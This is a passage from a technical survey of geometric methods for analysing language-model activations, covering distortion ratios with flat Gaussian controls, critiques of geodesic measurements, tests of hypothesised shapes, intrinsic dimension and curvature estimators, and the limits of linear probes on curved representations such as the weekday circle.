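High-dimensional data can produce large distortion ratios without any curvature. Take two independent points x and y from a Gaussian cloud, with variance σ² in each of D dimensions. Each coordinate of x − y has variance 2σ², so the squared distance has

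mean 2Dσ² and standard deviation 2σ²√(2D).

The standard deviation divided by the mean is √(2/D). Taking the square root of a quantity roughly halves its relative spread, so the distance itself varies by a fraction of about

1/√(2D).

In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B this is 1.1%, so nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart.

Any three such points form an almost equilateral triangle, so going from one corner to another through the third roughly doubles the distance. If two points have no edge between them, the ratio is therefore nearly 2 when the shortest path has two edges and nearly 3 when it has three. The exact values are a little lower because the graph uses the shortest edges available, but the effect is small. Among a thousand points in 4,096 dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is only about 3% closer than the average point, which lowers the two-edge ratio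 to about 1.94. The ratio is therefore close to the number of edges in the shortest path, which depends on K and the number of points. It doesn't measure curvature, since the cloud is flat.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the relative spread of distances is about 1/√(2D*), where

D* = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

D* equals D if all directions have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. With D* = 50, distances still vary by only about 10%. A few outlier coordinates can bring the ratio down without changing the shape of the concept, because they lower D*, which spreads the distances out.

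Noise alone can cause the problem, even when the concept's shape is known. Suppose that each weekday activation is the day's point on the circle plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each of 4,096 coordinates. Two activations are then typically 4.53 apart if they are for the same day, 4.61 for neighbouring days and 4.93 for days three steps apart. An activation's nearest neighbours still come mostly from its own day or a neighbouring one, but nearly all of each edge's length comes from noise. So a path from a Monday activation to a Thursday one through Tuesday and Wednesday is about 2.8 times as long as the straight line, compared with 1.335 times without noise. Averaging 20 prompts per day reduces the noise but does not remove the problem. The averages for neighbouring days are 1.33 apart and those for days three steps apart are 2.20 apart, which gives a ratio of 1.82 for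 days three steps apart. The mean ratio rises from 1.15 without noise to 1.42. A researcher comparing two layers could easily mistake a difference in noise for a difference in curvature.

A distortion ratio therefore needs a flat control, a cloud with no curvature but with the same covariance and sample size as the data:

1. Apply all the preprocessing, then compute the mean and covariance of the activations.
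2. Draw the same number of points from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Build the graph by the same rule, with the same K, and compute the same summary.
4. Repeat this perhaps a hundred times and see where the real value falls among the control values.

A control point can be drawn by subtracting the mean from the n activations, multiplying each result by its own random number from a standard normal distribution, adding up the products, dividing by √(n − 1) and adding the mean back. The covariance doesn't need to be invertible, so this works even with 140 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. With only seven class means, the control values will scatter widely, so only a very large difference will stand out.

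An excess over the control may still not be due to curvature. Holes or separate clusters, which a Gaussian cloud lacks, can also make paths longer than the control's, even when the data lie in a plane. The control does remove the effects of dimension, variance and sample size, which are probably the largest sources of error in high-dimensional activations.

A low correlation is hard to interpret for the same reason. Souza and Mehta found correlations as low as 0.55, for ear tissue, and described the nonlinearity across their tissues as modest. In a flat, high-dimensional cloud, path lengths depend mostly on the number of edges while straight-line distances barely vary, so the correlation can be well below 1 without any curvature. They also used raw counts for the sperm-producing tissue but rank-based scores for the others, so the gap between 0.9 and 0.55 may partly reflect the change of scale.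 A matched flat control for each tissue would help separate these explanations.

### The measurement in the Curveball paper

Raval and colleagues trained neural networks to learn the surface instead of using neighbour graphs. They collected activations from multiple-choice prompts for four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each concept they trained an ensemble of variational autoencoders. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an activation into a short code z, and its decoder f turns the code back into an activation. The variational kind also keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

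The decoder describes a surface in activation space. If J(z) is the decoder's Jacobian, a small step dz in the code moves the decoded activation by J dz, whose squared length is dzᵀJᵀJ dz. The matrix

g(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

is the "pulled-back" metric. It measures steps between codes by the distance they cover in activation space. Raval and colleagues averaged g over the ensemble, added a small constant to its diagonal, and searched for the path between two codes with the least energy under this metric, adjusting the intermediate points by gradient descent. The length of that path is their geodesic distance. They divided it by the straight-line distance between the codes:

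ratio = (length of the path under g) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

Raval and colleagues computed the ratio of distance along the manifold to straight-line distance for 500 random pairs of activations per concept. Many ratios were far above 1, and their distributions differed between concepts. Based on these results, they rejected the hypothesis that activation space is linear.

The path length in the ratio is measured in units of activation space, while ‖z₁ − z₂‖ is measured in units of the code. A flat decoder, f(z) = Az + b, has Jacobian A everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line of length ‖A(z₁ − z₂)‖. The ratio is 2 for every pair if A doubles all lengths, and ½ if A halves them. If A stretches one direction of the code by a factor of 3 and leaves another unchanged, the ratio ranges from 1 to 3 depending on direction, so a flat surface can also produce a wide distribution of values.

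This is likely to matter in practice, because training keeps the codes at a scale near 1 whatever the scale of the activations, and the decoder has to make up the difference. Multiplying all the activations and the decoder's output by ten would raise every ratio about tenfold without changing the manifold's shape. Differences in the ratio between concepts may therefore reflect how widely the activations spread rather than how much the manifold bends.

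It is also unclear whether the metric includes a term for changes in the decoder's predicted variance, because the main text includes it but the appendix leaves it out. Where the variance changes, this term lengthens paths without bending the surface. The appendix also describes the autoencoders as independently trained, each with its own encoder. The same code could therefore stand for different activations in different autoencoders, so it is unclear what an average of their metrics at one code measures.

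A simple correction is to divide by the distance between the decoded activations, ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, so that the numerator and denominator have the same units. For a single decoder without the extra terms, the corrected ratio is at least 1, because no path is shorter than the straight line between its ends, and it is exactly 1 on a flat surface that contains that line. Values below 1 in the original ratio would clearly indicate the mismatch in units. The corrected ratio would still need a flat control, this time autoencoders trained on Gaussian data with matched covariance, because a flexible decoder may bend to fit noise.

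The published ratios are therefore not grounds for rejecting linearity, but they also do not show that the activations are flat. Other methods have found circles and helices, which are a good reason to expect some curvature. Raval and colleagues report that the ratio rose with curvature on artificial data on patches of spheres, so a measure of this general kind can respond to curvature when the experimenter controls the shape. Their steering comparisons do not depend on the formula.

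Even a correct ratio above 1 would not refute the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose that a network represents two features in perpendicular directions and that every input has exactly one of them, with varying strength. The activations then form an L, with one arm along each direction. The path along the L from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through the corner and has length 2, while the straight line has length 1.41, so the ratio is 1.41. The ratio exceeds 1 because the region that the activations occupy is bent, even though the network encodes each feature as a straight direction, as the hypothesis requires.

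### Testing named shapes

Instead of asking how far a set of activations departs from flatness, a researcher can propose particular shapes and see which fits best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for this. The researcher first writes down the distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) that two labels would have if the hypothesis were true. For a line, it is the difference between the labels. For a circle, with labels running from 0 to 1 around the year, it is the chord 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ is the difference. For separate clusters, it is 0 for equal labels and 1 for all others. The method then finds the linear projection W that minimises

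Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over pairs of activations. The score is the "stress" on activations that played no part in the fitting:

stress = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

Low stress means that some projection of the activations has the proposed shape. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes on questions about time in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They repeated tenfold cross-validation five times, resampled the data 500 times to break ties, and tested whether the winning shape was significantly better than the rest.

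In the instruction-tuned models, calendar dates fitted a circle best, durations and frequencies a line with logarithmic spacing, and historical events a semicircle. The prompt could change the shape. At the end of the prompt in Llama-3.2-3B, people's birthdays formed a circle when the prompt asked who was oldest, but separate clusters when it asked who was born in summer. Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the activations at the date. Noise in a two-dimensional subspace found by the method reduced the model's accuracy, but noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently uses the information in that subspace, but this doesn't show that it depends on the circular shape, because the noise would reduce accuracy either way.

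This method has advantages over the distortion ratio for predicting tool failure. It needs no neighbour graph, and the linear projection can ignore directions unrelated to the concept, such as the noise that raised the weekday ratio to 1.82. A well-supported shape also has a known distortion ratio, which is 1 everywhere for a line and averages 1.17 for a filled circle. If separate clusters fit best, no continuous path connects the values, and a geodesic distance between them would be an artifact of the graph.

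It is also limited to ranking the shapes that the researcher supplies, and Tiblias and colleagues note that the stress scores are often close together. One of the seven candidates, a circle with distances measured along the arc, is at a slight disadvantage. The negative eigenvalues in the weekday example show that no projection can reproduce such distances exactly, so even perfectly circular activations would have some stress under that hypothesis.

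Concepts with few values pose a more serious problem. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the mean activations of the seven weekdays will usually span six dimensions, if only because of small irregularities. A linear projection can then send the seven means to any seven positions, including a circle with the days in the wrong order. New prompts about the same seven days won't expose this, since their activations will lie near the same means. Tiblias and colleagues ran a control with randomised labels, and for durations in Llama-3.2-3B the score fell from 2.17 to 0.47 (higher is better). But randomising labels prompt by prompt destroys the classes as well as their order. For weekdays, a stricter control would swap the labels of whole classes, such as all Tuesday and all Friday prompts. Another would be to fit the projection on six days and check whether the seventh falls in the remaining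 gap.

### When cosine similarity encodes distance along the manifold

Both approaches take for granted that distance along the manifold means something. Modell and colleagues give conditions under which it does. Besides the continuous correspondence between a concept's values and directions in activation space, they assume that for nearby values z and z′ the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance d between the values:

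cosine similarity = g(d²)

where g is smooth and decreases from 1 as d grows from 0. The function g is otherwise unknown, and for values far apart the cosine similarity may behave in any way.

The main result follows from a short calculation. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small d, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so the squared distance is approximately −2g′(0)d², and the distance itself is

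√(−2g′(0)) × d.

Each small step between values thus becomes a step in activation space that is longer or shorter by a fixed factor. Adding up the steps along a path gives

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

The shortest paths also correspond. On the weekday circle, with d in days, the cosine similarity is cos(2πd/7), which gives g′(0) = −½(2π/7)² and a factor of 2π/7 = 0.898. This is the arc length for one day in the earlier table.

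To test the prediction, Modell and colleagues estimated geodesic distances with a neighbour graph and compared them with distances between the concept's values. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation with distance around the calendar was 0.97. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small, the order along the curve was almost perfect (rank correlation above 0.99), but path lengths were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were further apart than earlier ones. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation rose to 0.99.

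The logarithmic scale is plausible, since recent years probably appear more often in the training text and in more varied contexts, but the researchers adopted it after the plain scale had failed. A fresh test on another model, with that model's release date in the formula, would be more convincing than the 0.99. The researchers also had to project the text embeddings onto a few principal components before the distances matched the calendar, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. The result for dates therefore applies to one part of the representation, which the researchers chose because it resembled the calendar.

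If the theory holds for a concept, equal steps along the manifold are equal steps in meaning, which is a reason to compare values by geodesic rather than straight-line distance. The theory does not determine the distortion ratio, because the ratio for Monday and Thursday also depends on the straight line between them, and the assumption about cosine similarity covers only values that are close together. Two models could have the same path lengths between days but different ratios, for example if the loop in one of them also rises and falls along a third dimension, as it does in Mistral 7B. Calculating path length from the theory also requires intermediate values. Gupta and colleagues found none between the weekdays of Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves the theory without a continuous path, so a researcher can compute a path length there only by first choosing a curve through the seven points.

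## Estimating local dimension and curvature

The distortion ratio compares activations that may be far apart, so it needs a path across the whole set. Local intrinsic dimension and extrinsic curvature can be estimated from the neighbourhood of one activation, but both estimates are sensitive to noise and to gaps between samples.

### Dimension from two neighbours

In a region of dimension d, the number of points within distance r of a centre grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling the radius doubles the number of points on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet and multiplies it by 32 in five dimensions. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures this growth with two distances per point: r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. The derivation has four steps:

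1. Suppose that the points fall independently and with constant density within distance r₂ of the centre. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in that ball.
2. A ball of radius r takes up a share (r/r₂)^d of the volume of the larger ball, so the chance that r₁ is below r is (r/r₂)^d.
3. Let μ = r₂/r₁. This ratio exceeds x whenever r₁ is below r₂/x, so P(μ > x) = x^(−d).
4. Taking logarithms gives P(log μ > t) = e^(−dt), which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d.

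The density has cancelled out, and the estimate is the inverse of the average log ratio:

d̂ = 1 / mean(log μ)

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. If the mean log ratio is 0.2, the dimension d is 1/0.2 = 5, and a typical second neighbour is about 22% further away than the first. The mean log ratio falls from 1 on a line to 0.02 in 50 dimensions. With n points, the standard error is about d/√n if the ratios are independent, so 100 points would give 5 ± 0.5.

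Facco and colleagues obtain the estimate from a plot instead. They plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, where F is the share of points with a ratio no larger than μ, and take the slope of the line through the origin. The plot is also a useful check on the assumptions. It should be straight if they hold, though a straight plot does not prove them. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) made this plot for the tokens of one prompt in Llama 3 8B and reported that it was straight at every layer.

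### The Levina–Bickel estimator

Two distances per point are few, and Levina and Bickel had already shown in 2004 how to use more. Let T_j be the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Given T_k, the k − 1 closer neighbours fall at random inside the ball of radius T_k, and the likelihood of a dimension d is the product over them of

d × T_j^(d−1) / T_k^d.

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (k − 1)/d = Σ log(T_k/T_j), so the estimate is

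d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

For example, if the five nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the natural logs of the ratios of the largest distance to the other four average 0.184, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal, 5.4.

With k = 20, an estimate from one point has a standard deviation of about a quarter of its value, even under ideal conditions, so researchers average over many points. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) gives two ways to do this. The arithmetic mean of the estimates is too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), so it is 12.5% too high at k = 10 and infinite at k = 2. The harmonic mean, which averages the inverses, avoids most of this bias and is exactly the TwoNN formula at k = 2.

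A newer estimator, GRIDE, generalises TwoNN by comparing the distances to the n₁-th and n₂-th neighbours, usually with n₂ = 2n₁. Wider neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise, which matters most at short distances. But the density must then be constant and the surface nearly flat over a larger region.

### Seven evenly spaced days

All these estimators rely on random sampling, and the ideal weekday circle violates that assumption. Each day has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, 0.868, so every ratio is 1, every log ratio is 0, and TwoNN gives an infinite dimension. The Levina–Bickel estimate depends on k:

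| Neighbours used (k) | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 2 | infinite |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.4 |

The true dimension is 1. More points would not help TwoNN as long as they were evenly spaced. *IdEst* (2026) reports the same failure for evenly spaced points on a helix, where the TwoNN estimate diverged as the sample grew and the Levina–Bickel estimate also missed 1. Class means are therefore the wrong input for weekdays, months or round numbers. Individual activations are better, but using them requires checking which neighbours the estimate uses.

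### What dimension has tracked in language models

Most published dimension estimates are for a whole corpus, the tokens in one prompt, or the final tokens of many prompts, and very few are for a single concept.

Local dimension, averaged over a corpus, has changed with training. *Less is More* (2025) applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 60,000 tokens and averaged the results. Fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on a collection of dialogues lowered the average on held-out dialogues from the same collection, with a standardised difference of 1.19. The difference was only 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.1 on Wikipedia. In a classifier of emotions in dialogue, the average fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 over later passes. Validation loss rose strongly over the same later passes, so the rise in dimension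 accompanied overfitting.

The researchers also trained a small Transformer on addition modulo 197, a task on which models often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. In the runs that generalised, the dimension on the training data first rose and then fell. In the runs with 10% and 15% of the data, which did not generalise, it rose and then stayed flat. The fall began at about the time validation accuracy started to rise, so it could be used to detect generalisation without labels but gave little advance warning. They advise measuring changes in dimension from a model's starting value, because the absolute value depends on the sample and the neighbourhood size.

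Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the dimension of the token activations within each of 2,244 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, at every layer of four models. Texts with higher dimension had higher average surprisal, the negative log probability that the model gave to each next token. The output layer partly explains this. If next-token distributions were spread evenly over all distributions with D degrees of freedom, their average entropy would be about log D − 0.42 for large D, so more dimensions would mean more uncertainty. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation between the log dimension of the output scores and the average entropy was 0.6.

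The choice of points can weaken or even reverse this relationship. Viswanathan and colleagues compared their rank correlations for OPT-6.7B with earlier results by Cheng and colleagues, who used the last tokens of many texts:

| Points in the cloud | Estimator | Rank correlation with surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of one text | TwoNN | 0.69 |
| Tokens of one text | GRIDE, 4th and 8th neighbours | 0.73 |
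| Last tokens of many texts | Expected simplex skewness | 0.51 |
| Last tokens of many texts | TwoNN | 0.13 (p = 0.5) |
| Last tokens, several models and corpora | Wide neighbourhoods | −0.46 (p = 0.09) |

The two kinds of cloud also differ in dimension, which is about 10 for one text and about 40 for a dataset. Shuffling the words raises the dimension for one text and lowers it for a dataset.

The dimension of a prompt's activations at each layer can also help to classify the prompt. A linear probe on these dimensions separated malicious from benign prompts with 90 to 94% accuracy on three datasets of longer prompts. On one of the three, accuracy was only 59 to 68% for prompts of 100 to 500 tokens. On another, the benign prompts came from a general text collection and the malicious ones from elsewhere, so the probe may have separated the prompts by source.

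Joshi and colleagues studied the last token of multiple-choice questions in 28 models. The dimension of the perceptron outputs rose, peaked and fell across the layers. In most models, the peak was close to the first layer from which the output layer could decode a confident answer. The residual stream changed more gradually. This result describes how the activations for a set of questions spread out at each layer, not the shape of any concept in them.

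### One word or the whole vocabulary

When several activations share a word, the neighbourhood size determines what the estimate measures. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, worked out where the change occurs. Suppose that N activations come from n words, with m = N/n for each word, and that activations of the same word cluster together. If k is below m, a point's k nearest neighbours can all belong to its own word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. Once k reaches m, at least one neighbour belongs to another word. GRIDE compares the k-th neighbour with the (k/2)-th, so from k = 2m onwards both come from other words and the estimate describes the vocabulary. The transition begins at

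n = N/k.

Osman and colleagues tested this with 10,000 activations, from 1 to 10,000 different nouns, and six neighbourhood sizes. In all eight models, the transition occurred where the formula predicts, and the Levina–Bickel estimator gave the same result. Using more nouns lowered the estimated dimension below the transition and raised it above the transition.

In natural text, nouns had a higher estimated local dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. Prepositions had the higher estimate when the sample contained 25 words of each kind and 400 activations per word. In the natural text, the roughly 43 prepositions had about 230 activations each on average, and the more than 2,600 nouns had about four each, while k was 128. The estimate therefore mostly reflected variation within words for prepositions and between words for nouns.

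The same rule applies to the weekdays. With 20 prompts per day, GRIDE with k below 20 measures the scatter within single days and gives no information about the circle. With k of 40 or more, it measures only the arrangement of the days, but a neighbourhood of 40 activations already covers more than two of the seven days, and that much of the circle is too curved to look straight.

### How close these results come to a concept

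Sahoo and colleagues measured a different dimension for each of three kinds of reasoning, but the differences may come from the benchmarks they used. At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, the dimension was 20.6 for deductive, 28.5 for inductive and 33.6 for abductive questions, and a linear probe separated the three perfectly. Each kind came from its own benchmark, with its own topics, style and number of answer options. When the researchers removed everything that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the option count and the response length, the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

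That fall was almost inevitable. Each kind of reasoning had exactly one source, so removing the source removes the differences between the class means, and no linear probe can succeed when all classes have the same mean. The fall also does not explain the differences in dimension, because subtracting a constant vector from every activation in a class leaves the distances within that class unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues attribute these differences to format too, which is plausible, but format and reasoning always occur together in the data, so their effects cannot be separated.

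In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) come closest to a concept-level measurement. They estimated the dimension of activations for sentences about gender, race, religion and age in six models and found values between 4.3 and 6.9. Within any one model, the four concepts differed by at most 1.2. The sentences for all four concepts used the same 340 combinations of sentence frame and content, such as professions and activities, so the estimates probably reflect this shared material more than the concepts. Distinguishing "man" from "woman" needs only one direction, so most of the other variation must come from something other than that distinction.

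*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues, from theory and experiments, that common estimators do not track the true dimension of neural representations. An estimate can still be useful if it correlates with training progress or uncertainty, but a value of 5 does not mean that there are five features.

### Why dimension does not measure bending

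Even with a perfect estimate of dimension, a researcher could not predict from dimension alone whether linear tools will work. A linear probe can directly read any coordinate of a flat ten-dimensional subspace. The weekday circle is only one-dimensional, but it is harder for linear tools to handle because it is curved.

Comparing the local dimension with the number of flat dimensions needed to contain the data is more informative than the local dimension alone. For a circle, the two numbers are 1 and 2. For the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted, with one straight direction and four circles, they are 1 and 9. A large gap suggests that the data bend, but noise and separate clusters can also fill extra flat dimensions. Measuring the bend itself requires estimating curvature.

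### Estimating curvature from the height above a plane

Close to a point, a smooth surface rises above its tangent plane in proportion to the square of the distance. On a circle of radius R, a point at distance ρ along the tangent has height

h = R − √(R² − ρ²) ≈ ρ²/(2R).

This height is the "sagitta" of the arc, and it gives a simple estimator:

1. Take the k nearest neighbours of an activation and measure their positions relative to it.
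2. Apply PCA to the neighbours and keep the first d components, where d is the estimated local dimension. These span the approximate tangent plane.
3. Split each neighbour's displacement into a part within the plane, of length ρ, and a leftover part perpendicular to it, of height h.
4. Regress h on ρ². The slope estimates 1/(2R), so twice the slope estimates the curvature 1/R.

Hai and Li use an estimator of this kind and report the square of this quantity, κ = 1/R², as the curvature.

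The weekday circle has radius R = 1, so its curvature is 1. Around Monday, the two neighbouring days lie 0.782 away along the tangent and 0.377 above it. The slope of height against squared distance is 0.377/0.782² = 0.616, and the estimated curvature is twice that, 1.23. Adding Wednesday and Saturday raises the estimate to 2.6, because the quadratic approximation fails that far from Monday. With all seven days, PCA finds equal variance in both directions, so it can't identify a tangent line. The estimate is accurate only with neighbours much closer than the adjacent days, and the empty arcs in Llama-3.1-8B contain no such points.

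A single slope also averages over differences between directions. A cylinder of radius 1 has a curvature of 1 around its axis and 0 along it, but regressing height on squared distance in all directions gives 0.5. On a saddle, where the surface rises in one direction and falls equally in the other, signed heights cancel and the slope is 0. Fitting a separate coefficient for each pair of tangent directions captures these differences but needs more data. Seven dimensions require 28 coefficients for every perpendicular direction, counting each tangent direction paired with itself.

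### Extrinsic and intrinsic curvature

The sagitta measures extrinsic curvature, whereas intrinsic curvature depends only on distances along the surface. A surveyor who never left the surface of a sphere could detect its intrinsic curvature, for example, because the angles of a triangle on it add up to more than 180°. A circle has no intrinsic curvature, because one can cut and straighten it without stretching it. The same is true of every other curve, including the helix of numbers and the loop of months, so a method that estimates only intrinsic curvature must give 0 for all of them, however sharply they bend.

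The two kinds of curvature agree on a round sphere, where Hai and Li tested their estimator. They differ on a cylinder, where the intrinsic curvature is 0 but the sagitta estimate is positive. Hai and Li also describe a long, thin, spindle-shaped surface with rounded tips. Its intrinsic curvature can be at least 0.995 everywhere, close to the value of 1 for a sphere of radius 1, but the straight-line distance between its tips is 3.138, compared with 2 between opposite points on the sphere. Intrinsic curvature therefore does not determine how much shorter the straight line is than the path along the surface.

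### Other quantities called curvature

Some papers use the word for something else. Sahoo and colleagues take the nearest neighbours of each activation, find the variance σ_j² along each principal direction, and define local curvature as

1 − σ₁² / Σ σ_j².

The share of local variance outside the top direction mostly reflects dimension rather than curvature. In a flat patch with equal variance in d directions, it equals 1 − 1/d, or 0.9 for d = 10. For an arc of the unit circle extending half a radian on either side of a point, it is 0.017. As a measure of curvature, it would therefore rank a flat ten-dimensional subspace as far more curved than a circle.

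The same paper also measures how well classes are separated, in two ways. The separation ratio divides the distance between two class centres by the average of the two classes' mean radii. Hull contamination is the share of points that fall inside another class. A point counts as inside if its k-th nearest neighbour from that class is no further away than the 90th percentile of distances within the class. Ratios above 1 and contamination below 1.5% indicated separate clusters, but neither measure depends on whether a cluster is flat or bent.

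"Curvature" can also mean the angle between consecutive steps along the path formed by the activations of successive tokens. This turning angle describes the order of the points, not the surface they lie on. If three points are drawn independently from a flat, high-dimensional cloud, the angle is about 120°, because the second step tends to undo part of the first. Unrelated tokens would therefore produce sharp turns even in a flat space.

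The following table compares the measures on simple shapes of radius 1, where they have one:

| Shape | Local dimension | Flat dimensions needed | Extrinsic curvature | Intrinsic curvature | Variance share outside top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Flat plane | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cylinder | 2 | 3 | 0 to 1, by direction | 0 | about 0.5 |
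| Sphere | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | about 0.5 |
| Flat ten-dimensional subspace | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

### Calibration on known surfaces

Before applying their estimators to language models, Hai and Li tested them on artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they knew:

| Estimator | Test surfaces | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Sagitta, for κ | Spheres with κ from 0.25 to 4 | 0.17 (largest 0.28) |
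| Levina–Bickel, for dimension | Spheres of dimension 5 to 25 | 0.15 |
| TwoNN, for dimension | The same spheres | 0.17 |

Ranking the spheres by sagitta gave the correct order of curvature. An error of 17% in κ is only about 8 or 9% in 1/R, because κ = 1/R². Both dimension estimators underestimated the dimension, and the error grew as the dimension rose. On flat surfaces of dimension 25, the Levina–Bickel estimate was as low as about 15, or 40% too low. The differing dimension estimates that Sahoo and colleagues found, between 20.6 and 33.6, lie in this unreliable range, and each came from only about 200 correctly answered questions.

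Sparse sampling causes the underestimates. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour requires 2^d times as many points, which is 32 times as many in five dimensions and about 34 million times as many in 25. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are therefore far away, and a ball that contains them reaches the edge of the data or regions where points are rarer. The number of points in the ball then grows more slowly than r^d as its radius r increases, so the estimated dimension is too low.

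Noise raises the estimated dimension of a low-dimensional shape, because at distances shorter than the noise the data spread in every direction. In a sample of 140 points of pure noise with equal variance in 4,096 dimensions, the distances from any one point to the others vary by only about 1%, and the second-nearest neighbour is typically about 0.3% further away than the nearest. TwoNN therefore gives a dimension of roughly 300, far below the true 4,096. If the points are instead noisy weekday activations, with the standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate used earlier, the estimate is also in the hundreds, which is much too low for the noise and much too high for the underlying circle, whose dimension is 1.

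Noise affects curvature estimates differently. On a circle of radius 1, a neighbour 0.2 away along the tangent is only 0.02 above the tangent, so noise of 0.02 in that direction is as large as the height itself. Larger neighbourhoods make the height easier to detect but worsen the quadratic approximation, as in the weekday example. It is especially risky in thousands of dimensions to use the total length of the leftover part as the height. The weekday noise has a typical length of 3.2, and a bend of 0.5 perpendicular to it raises the total length only to 3.24, so the regression detects less than a tenth of the bend. Averaging many prompts, or projecting onto a few directions chosen using separate data, reduces this loss.

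An error in the estimated dimension d can also distort the curvature estimate. If noise leads a researcher to set d = 2 for a circle, the "tangent plane" contains the whole circle, every height is 0, and the circle appears flat. If d is too low for a flat surface, some of the variation along the surface counts as height. Researchers should therefore report curvature estimates for several values of both d and k.

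Hai and Li's errors indicate how accurate the estimators can be on smooth, round surfaces. The errors may be larger on activations, which also have clusters, uneven density and noise that is stronger in some directions. A better calibration would use a circle or sphere of known radius, with the same number of dimensions and sample size as the activations and with noise whose covariance matches the scatter within classes. Running the estimator on a flat Gaussian cloud would also show how much curvature it estimates when there is none. Hai and Li use their own curvature values for language models only to explain qualitatively how bending could limit a linear probe, not as precise measurements.

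## Predicting whether a linear probe will work

A linear probe often works on a curved representation, as the weekday circle shows, even though it can only separate activations with flat boundaries. Whether it fails depends on which values it has to separate and how widely the activations for each value scatter.

### Straight cuts through the weekday circle

Suppose a probe has to tell weekend days from working days. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle, so we can rotate the circle until the point halfway between them is at the far right. Both weekend days then have a horizontal coordinate of 0.90, and no working day exceeds 0.22, so a vertical line at 0.56 separates the two groups. In the original coordinates, this probe has weights (0.223, −0.975) and constant −0.56.

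A line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear probe works on the ideal circle of days exactly when the days in each class are consecutive. It cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. In general, a linear probe can separate two classes when their convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that contain them) do not overlap. Here they do overlap, because the triangle with corners at Monday, Wednesday and Friday crosses the quadrilateral formed by the other days.

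There are 128 ways to divide seven days into two labelled classes. If the days lie on a circle, a straight line can produce 44 of these divisions. Thomas Cover's 1965 formula gives the same number for any seven points in a plane, provided that no three lie on a line. If all seven points lie on a line, only 14 divisions are possible. The circle allows more because it spans two dimensions instead of one. In real models, the mean activations for the seven days usually span six dimensions, so a linear probe can divide them in all 128 ways. Whether it also separates individual activations depends on how they scatter around those means.

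Curvature causes more trouble when the probe has to estimate a number. The best linear estimate of the day number k, which runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, is

3 − cos(2πk/7) − 2.08 sin(2πk/7).

If a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, the best linear probe for the day's number (Monday = 0, Sunday = 6) explains 66% of the variance. It predicts 2.0 for Monday, higher than its predictions for Tuesday (0.75) and Wednesday (1.2), because a linear function can't reproduce the jump from 6 back to 0 between Sunday and Monday. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by training two probes, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine, since both are linear in the activation.

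Two studies of language models found concepts that could be read linearly even though the activations had complicated geometry. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish values of a parameter between 300 and 700. A few directions dominated the readout even though the activations lay on a highly curved manifold. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested whether activations could be used to tell if a model's answer was correct. The activations had an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12, but the signal occupied only 2 to 8 dimensions, and a flat boundary between the two class means was enough to read it. Describing each class by several points instead of one mean made the results worse.

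A successful probe does not show what shape a concept has or whether the model uses it. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad et al., 2026) tested these properties separately for arithmetic concepts. Nearly every concept was readable, but the directions for different concepts overlapped substantially.

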